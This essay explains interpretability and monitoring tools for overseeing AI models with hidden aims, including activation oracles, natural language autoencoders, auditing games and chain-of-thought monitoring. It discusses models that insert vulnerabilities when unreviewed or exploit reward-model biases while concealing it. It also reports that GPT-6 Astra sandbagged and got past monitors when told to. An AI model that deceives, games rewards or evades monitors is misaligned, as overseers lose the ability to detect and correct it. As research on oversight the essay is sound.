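Hubinger lists four things that Amp(M) would need to learn about M. Take the coding model that inserts a vulnerability when nobody will review its work:

- **What M knows**, including knowledge that shapes its output without appearing there. This model knows which module contains the vulnerability.
- **What its decisions depend on.** Its good behaviour depends on whether it expects a review.
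- **What it would do in situations that nobody can stage**, such as receiving the factors of RSA-2048.
- **What it is aiming for**, if it searches among possible plans. This model prefers plans that get more of its code used, whether or not the code is good.

Some situations are also too dangerous to stage. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats this as the most fundamental problem in controlling what AIs want. Developers need an AI to reject catastrophic options, but they can't safely test whether it would.

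A tool can be useful for detecting faults even if it finds them only some of the time, but it can certify that there are none only if faults are almost certainly absent when it finds none. In the earlier example, P_M initially assigned a 5% probability to M having a bad aim, and developers accepted a risk of ε = 0.1%. With those numbers, an inspection can certify M only if it misses at most 1.9% of bad aims.

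### Inspecting, training and building

Hubinger describes three ways to get this understanding. Developers can inspect M after training, train it to be easy to understand, or give it an architecture that is easy to understand from the start. He expects that they will need some combination of the three.

Inspection doesn't change M, so it doesn't reduce its performance, but it has required a lot of human work. *Transparency Trichotomy*, a post that compares the three approaches, gives the example of researchers who studied the first layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and judged that 28 of the layer's 64 features were Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle. Automated tools would scale better, but they are more likely to measure a stand-in for understanding, which a deceptive model could learn to satisfy.

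Training for transparency scales more easily, because developers can add a transparency score to the loss of a model of any size. But they have to define a score that is simple enough to compute throughout training. One attempt trained networks to behave like decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, but the networks didn't become easier to understand.

Transparent architectures get harder to understand as they grow. People can read a decision tree with five variables but not one with five million. The names given to a model's parts can also mislead. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a part called the value network, but its training doesn't guarantee that this part only estimates values. *Transparency Trichotomy* found no transparent architecture that could compete with ordinary neural networks.

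Amplification could combine inspection with training by using Amp(M)'s verdict on M as the training signal, so nobody would have to write a formula for transparency. A commenter objected that all three approaches depend on "understanding a model", which nobody has defined well enough to train on. Researchers might identify every filter in a network and still not notice that the filters together carry out a search. The reply was that the post had made almost no progress on this problem, but that the choice of approach affects what kind of understanding to look for.

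### A model in three parts

Hubinger sketches two kinds of model that might be transparent enough. Hubinger bases one sketch on the assumption that the most capable models will be coherent optimisers, which search for the best way to achieve a consistent objective. Developers could then divide M into a world model that predicts what would happen, a search procedure that looks for plans, and an objective that ranks them.

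All three approaches to transparency would contribute. The architecture would give each part a separate place. Inspection would check that each part stayed there, for example that M had no second objective hidden in its world model. Training would reward M for passing these checks. Amp(M) could then read the objective directly and would only need to confirm that the other two parts were *value-neutral*, meaning they didn't favour one set of aims over another.

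This second check is necessary because a good objective doesn't help if the world model is biased. If a transit planner's world model always underestimates noise, the planner will ruin quiet streets even if its objective gives them the right weight. Hubinger suggests testing for neutrality by measuring how much more an action helps achieve some goals than others.

Rohin Shah doubted that future models would divide this way. He guessed that many ways of thinking intelligently don't separate neatly into a world model, search and an objective. He was happy for researchers to study such a system for insight but worried about proposing it as an actual plan. When others asked why he had singled out a fairly small part of Hubinger's post, he said he couldn't explain clearly what bothered him and dropped the comment from his newsletter.

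Even so, his doubt is a serious problem for the sketch. Developers can build three separate components, but training determines what each one learns to do. If the most capable models mix prediction with preference, enforcing the separation could make M much less capable.

### A model that only predicts

In the other sketch, developers avoid giving M an objective by training it purely to predict, and they inspect it to verify that it contains a world model and no search. Since a predictor doesn't choose actions, Amp(M) becomes a person who reads M's world model with tools and uses what they learn to decide what to do. Hubinger's main worry is that a person working this way might not be able to keep up with other AI systems.

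He also thinks the world model may be one of the easiest parts to extract, because it should be the part of M that shares the most information with the outside world.

A commenter questioned whether a powerful predictor could work without search. For example, Apple's share price on the day the company reveals a new iPhone may depend on whether its engineers solved some technical problem. To predict the price, M might estimate the chance that they did by searching for a solution itself. Another commenter replied that M could use search in this way and still be passive towards the world.

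That reply weakens the sketch considerably, because the overseer can no longer reject M just for containing search. An excellent predictor may need to search, so the overseer has to determine what the search is for, which requires reading an objective after all.

### Machinery that training must have exercised

Both sketches require a lot of the inspector, but Christiano has an argument that would reduce the work. A malign failure uses M's intelligence to do something bad. M is intelligent only because training improved its performance on the training data, so a part of M that did nothing in training can't be intelligent. A malign failure must therefore use machinery that ran during training, under conditions that now make it behave badly.

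If this is right, the overseer doesn't have to understand M on every possible input. It can examine the mechanisms M uses on ordinary training data and ask what would make those same mechanisms cause harm. Christiano imagines aliens who simulate human evolution to produce mathematicians. The humans solve every problem they are given, so their behaviour looks reliable. If the aliens could read their thoughts, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise.

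Christiano clarified that M can act intelligently outside its training data, but only by using abilities it gained in training. Shah had initially thought the argument assumed it couldn't.

An overseer can learn from the argument where to look, but not what would make the machinery turn harmful. A coding model uses its knowledge of vulnerabilities every time it fixes one, so finding that machinery active in training doesn't show that the model is harmful. A tiny rule that needs no intelligence of its own could switch the model from fixing vulnerabilities to inserting them. Christiano thinks M must in some sense be testing for the dangerous condition during training, which would give an overseer something to find. But a model that hasn't yet become deceptive may have no such test, and the argument doesn't cover benign failures. Christiano called the discussion extremely subtle and easy to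 get wrong.

### Asking questions about activations

As M processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. The researchers add an activation v from the target to the oracle's own internal state h at each placeholder, after scaling v to the same length as h:

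h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations.

The tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, a model followed instructions that it wouldn't reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracle matched or beat methods that don't look inside the model on only two of three tasks. One of those methods, having the model continue a text that begins "The secret is", did at least as well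 as the others.

These results concern what M knows. They support using oracles to detect secrets, but an oracle that misses the secret word 79% of the time can't certify that a model has none. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, yet they could read versions that had since been trained further. This is encouraging for the checkpoint scheme, where an overseer built from Mᵢ would have to read Mᵢ₊₁ in much the same way.

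An overseer that needs calibrated probabilities would find these oracles hard to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that their answers include no indication of confidence, and cites a test on safety tasks in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle can score well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. The overseer then learns little more than it would from reading the transcript.

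### Turning activations into text and back

Most activations don't come with a correct description, which makes it hard to train a model to describe them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a training method that doesn't need one. One copy of the target model turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text, and another copy, cut off at the layer h came from, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimizes |h − ĥ|². The reconstructions captured 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in h, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

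The Anthropic team used this method to look for unstated *evaluation awareness*, a model's belief that it is being tested. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned being evaluated. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

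This matters for the average-case guarantee, which fails if M can recognise deployment. The researchers showed that the flag rate rises and falls as expected when they strengthen or weaken M's representation of being tested, but they caution that the rate isn't calibrated. For example, in a scenario that tests whether M will resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's own written reasoning did. Even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit mention of the test didn't reveal that awareness.

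The method can also reveal what a decision depends on. In one experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, although its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", translated both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because editing the reward in the description changed the decision. But the experiment covers only one decision, and the researchers already suspected its cause.

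### When the description is wrong

Many individual claims in the descriptions are false. For example, the description produced from a passage about Korean history may name a king the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before the main training, the translating models are first trained on descriptions written by Claude. The experiment compared ordinary descriptions with ones that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. After the main training, the two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, scoring 0.70 and 0.68. But 99.3% of the claims from the version trained on falsehoods were implausible. The ordinary version was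 also unreliable. Only 7.6% of its claims were judged plausible, down from 21% before the main training.

A good reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that a description is true. False statements may carry enough of a pattern for the second model to decode, and both versions usually got the last word of the text right, which matters a lot for the score. The experiment used a small model and a fifth as much training data as Anthropic used in its own run on that model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made claims about themes that were true 64% of the time. That accuracy is high enough to help form a suspicion but far too low for certification.

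Starting the translator as a copy of M also brings back the recursion problem, because the copy would share any reason M has to hide things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the translator may report honestly even when M wouldn't, because training rewards it for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. However, training would first have to remove any such reason.

### An audit of a hidden objective

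In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced *auditing games*, in which investigators look for a trait that researchers have trained a model to have and to conceal. The Anthropic team tried their autoencoder on a version of one of these models, built from Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included invented documents describing 52 biases in *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers and to conceal this.

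The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model, and in some versions of the test it could also use the autoencoder or search the training data. It succeeded if its report showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models; identifying a habit, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, was not enough.

Agents with the autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which the researchers hadn't reliably seen with earlier tools. Noqta (2026), a secondary source, reports a success rate of 12% to 15%, compared with under 3% for agents without the autoencoder.

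Of all these experiments, the audit comes closest to reading M's objective, and it succeeds at detection. But if an audit misses a bad aim 85% of the time, a clean result lowers a 5% probability of a bad aim only to 4.3%. Running the audit 25 times would bring the miss rate below the required 1.9% if the runs were independent, but they may all miss the same thing. For example, reward models never appeared in the descriptions produced by an autoencoder trained on a later layer. The researchers chose the right layer because earlier work had already found the relevant representation there, and an overseer looking for an unknown aim wouldn't have that guidance.

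The training data was sometimes a better source than the model. Agents that could search only the early training documents often found the invented ones almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help them. Agents with access to all the data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be. This supports Hubinger's suggestion that an overseer should study M's history, although the training data might not describe a bad aim that arose by accident.

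### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a different way of reading activations in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their *Jacobian lens* doesn't need another model to write descriptions. It measures how a small change to M's internal state at layer ℓ would affect M's final state, now or later in the text, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

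J = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying an activation by J and applying M's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes M more likely to output. Averaging over many prompts identifies concepts that M can readily put into words in general, whether or not it is about to do so.

The lens found "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. These words are clues to an objective. In some safety tests, it also found "fake" and "fictional". Removing those representations sometimes exposed harmful tendencies that the model had been concealing.

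That last result is one of the few that address situations nobody can stage. Developers may be unable to build a test that M mistakes for real use, but they can partly remove its belief that it is being tested and see what it does. This won't work for the RSA-2048 trigger, where the overseer would have to add an experience instead of removing a belief.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that when they suppress these representations, the model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but struggles with more complex reasoning. This gives Christiano's argument some support. If a harmful plan takes several steps of reasoning, some of it may have to pass through a part of M that an overseer can read.

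A clean reading still doesn't guarantee that M is safe. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly uninterpretable. Most of the model's processing lies outside the representations the lens reads. A simple rule such as "behave differently after this date" might operate there without M ever being ready to put it into words.

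### Asking the model about itself

An overseer could also ask M directly what it is thinking. To check the answer, researchers need another way to know the truth. One approach is to insert a concept into the model's activations and ask the model what it notices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey that found models can sometimes identify the inserted concept. This shows that models have some access to their internal states, but because they succeed only sometimes, an overseer could use their reports to detect problems, not to guarantee that there are none.

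*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a way to train this ability. For example, to teach an explainer which inputs activate a particular internal feature, researchers run the model on many inputs, work out the answer with an outside procedure, and train the explainer to give the same answer. Such an explainer could help an overseer learn what M knows and what its decisions depend on. But the training needs questions that the outside procedure can already answer, and the procedure can't determine how M would react to the factors of RSA-2048.

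A model that can describe its own aims accurately could still lie about them. The inserted-concept test doesn't show whether it would, because the model has no reason to lie in that test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that when M is asked a follow-up question, it can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation. If M then says it was in a test, it may not have recognised this when it gave its original answer.

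### Training on what the overseer reads

All of these tools become less trustworthy if developers train M until the tools find nothing. Christiano warned that repeated selection might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. Suppose training could produce 100 faulty models, of which 90 have faults that a tool detects 99% of the time and 10 have faults it never detects. The tool would catch about 89 and pass roughly 11. Ten of those 11 have faults it can't detect, so a second inspection with the same tool would catch only about 8% of the models that passed the first. Christiano thought that developers who weren't very confident in their methods should treat a single potentially catastrophic discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

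More hopefully, training can also change what M thinks. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. So, at least in these experiments, what the model would say was linked to how it acted. This shows that developers can influence some of M's decisions through its reports, but not that M will report an aim it wants to protect.

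Many current models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the monitoring has become less reliable. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade publication, puts that control at 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol.

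When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. It could also get past OpenAI's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The tests don't show that Astra hides its reasoning without being told to.

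Developers may lose this view into a model even if they never punish it for bad thoughts. Forkast links the change in Astra to *recurrent depth*, an architecture that lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything. If that is right, the architecture makes the model less transparent, and developers may have adopted it because it made the model more capable.

Monitoring the chain of thought is still useful because it can reveal what M knows and what it is aiming for. But a clean record from Astra is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same record from a model that can't control what it writes there. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other alignment tests also point to better behaviour, but some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to see. OpenAI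 concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely on the chain of thought.
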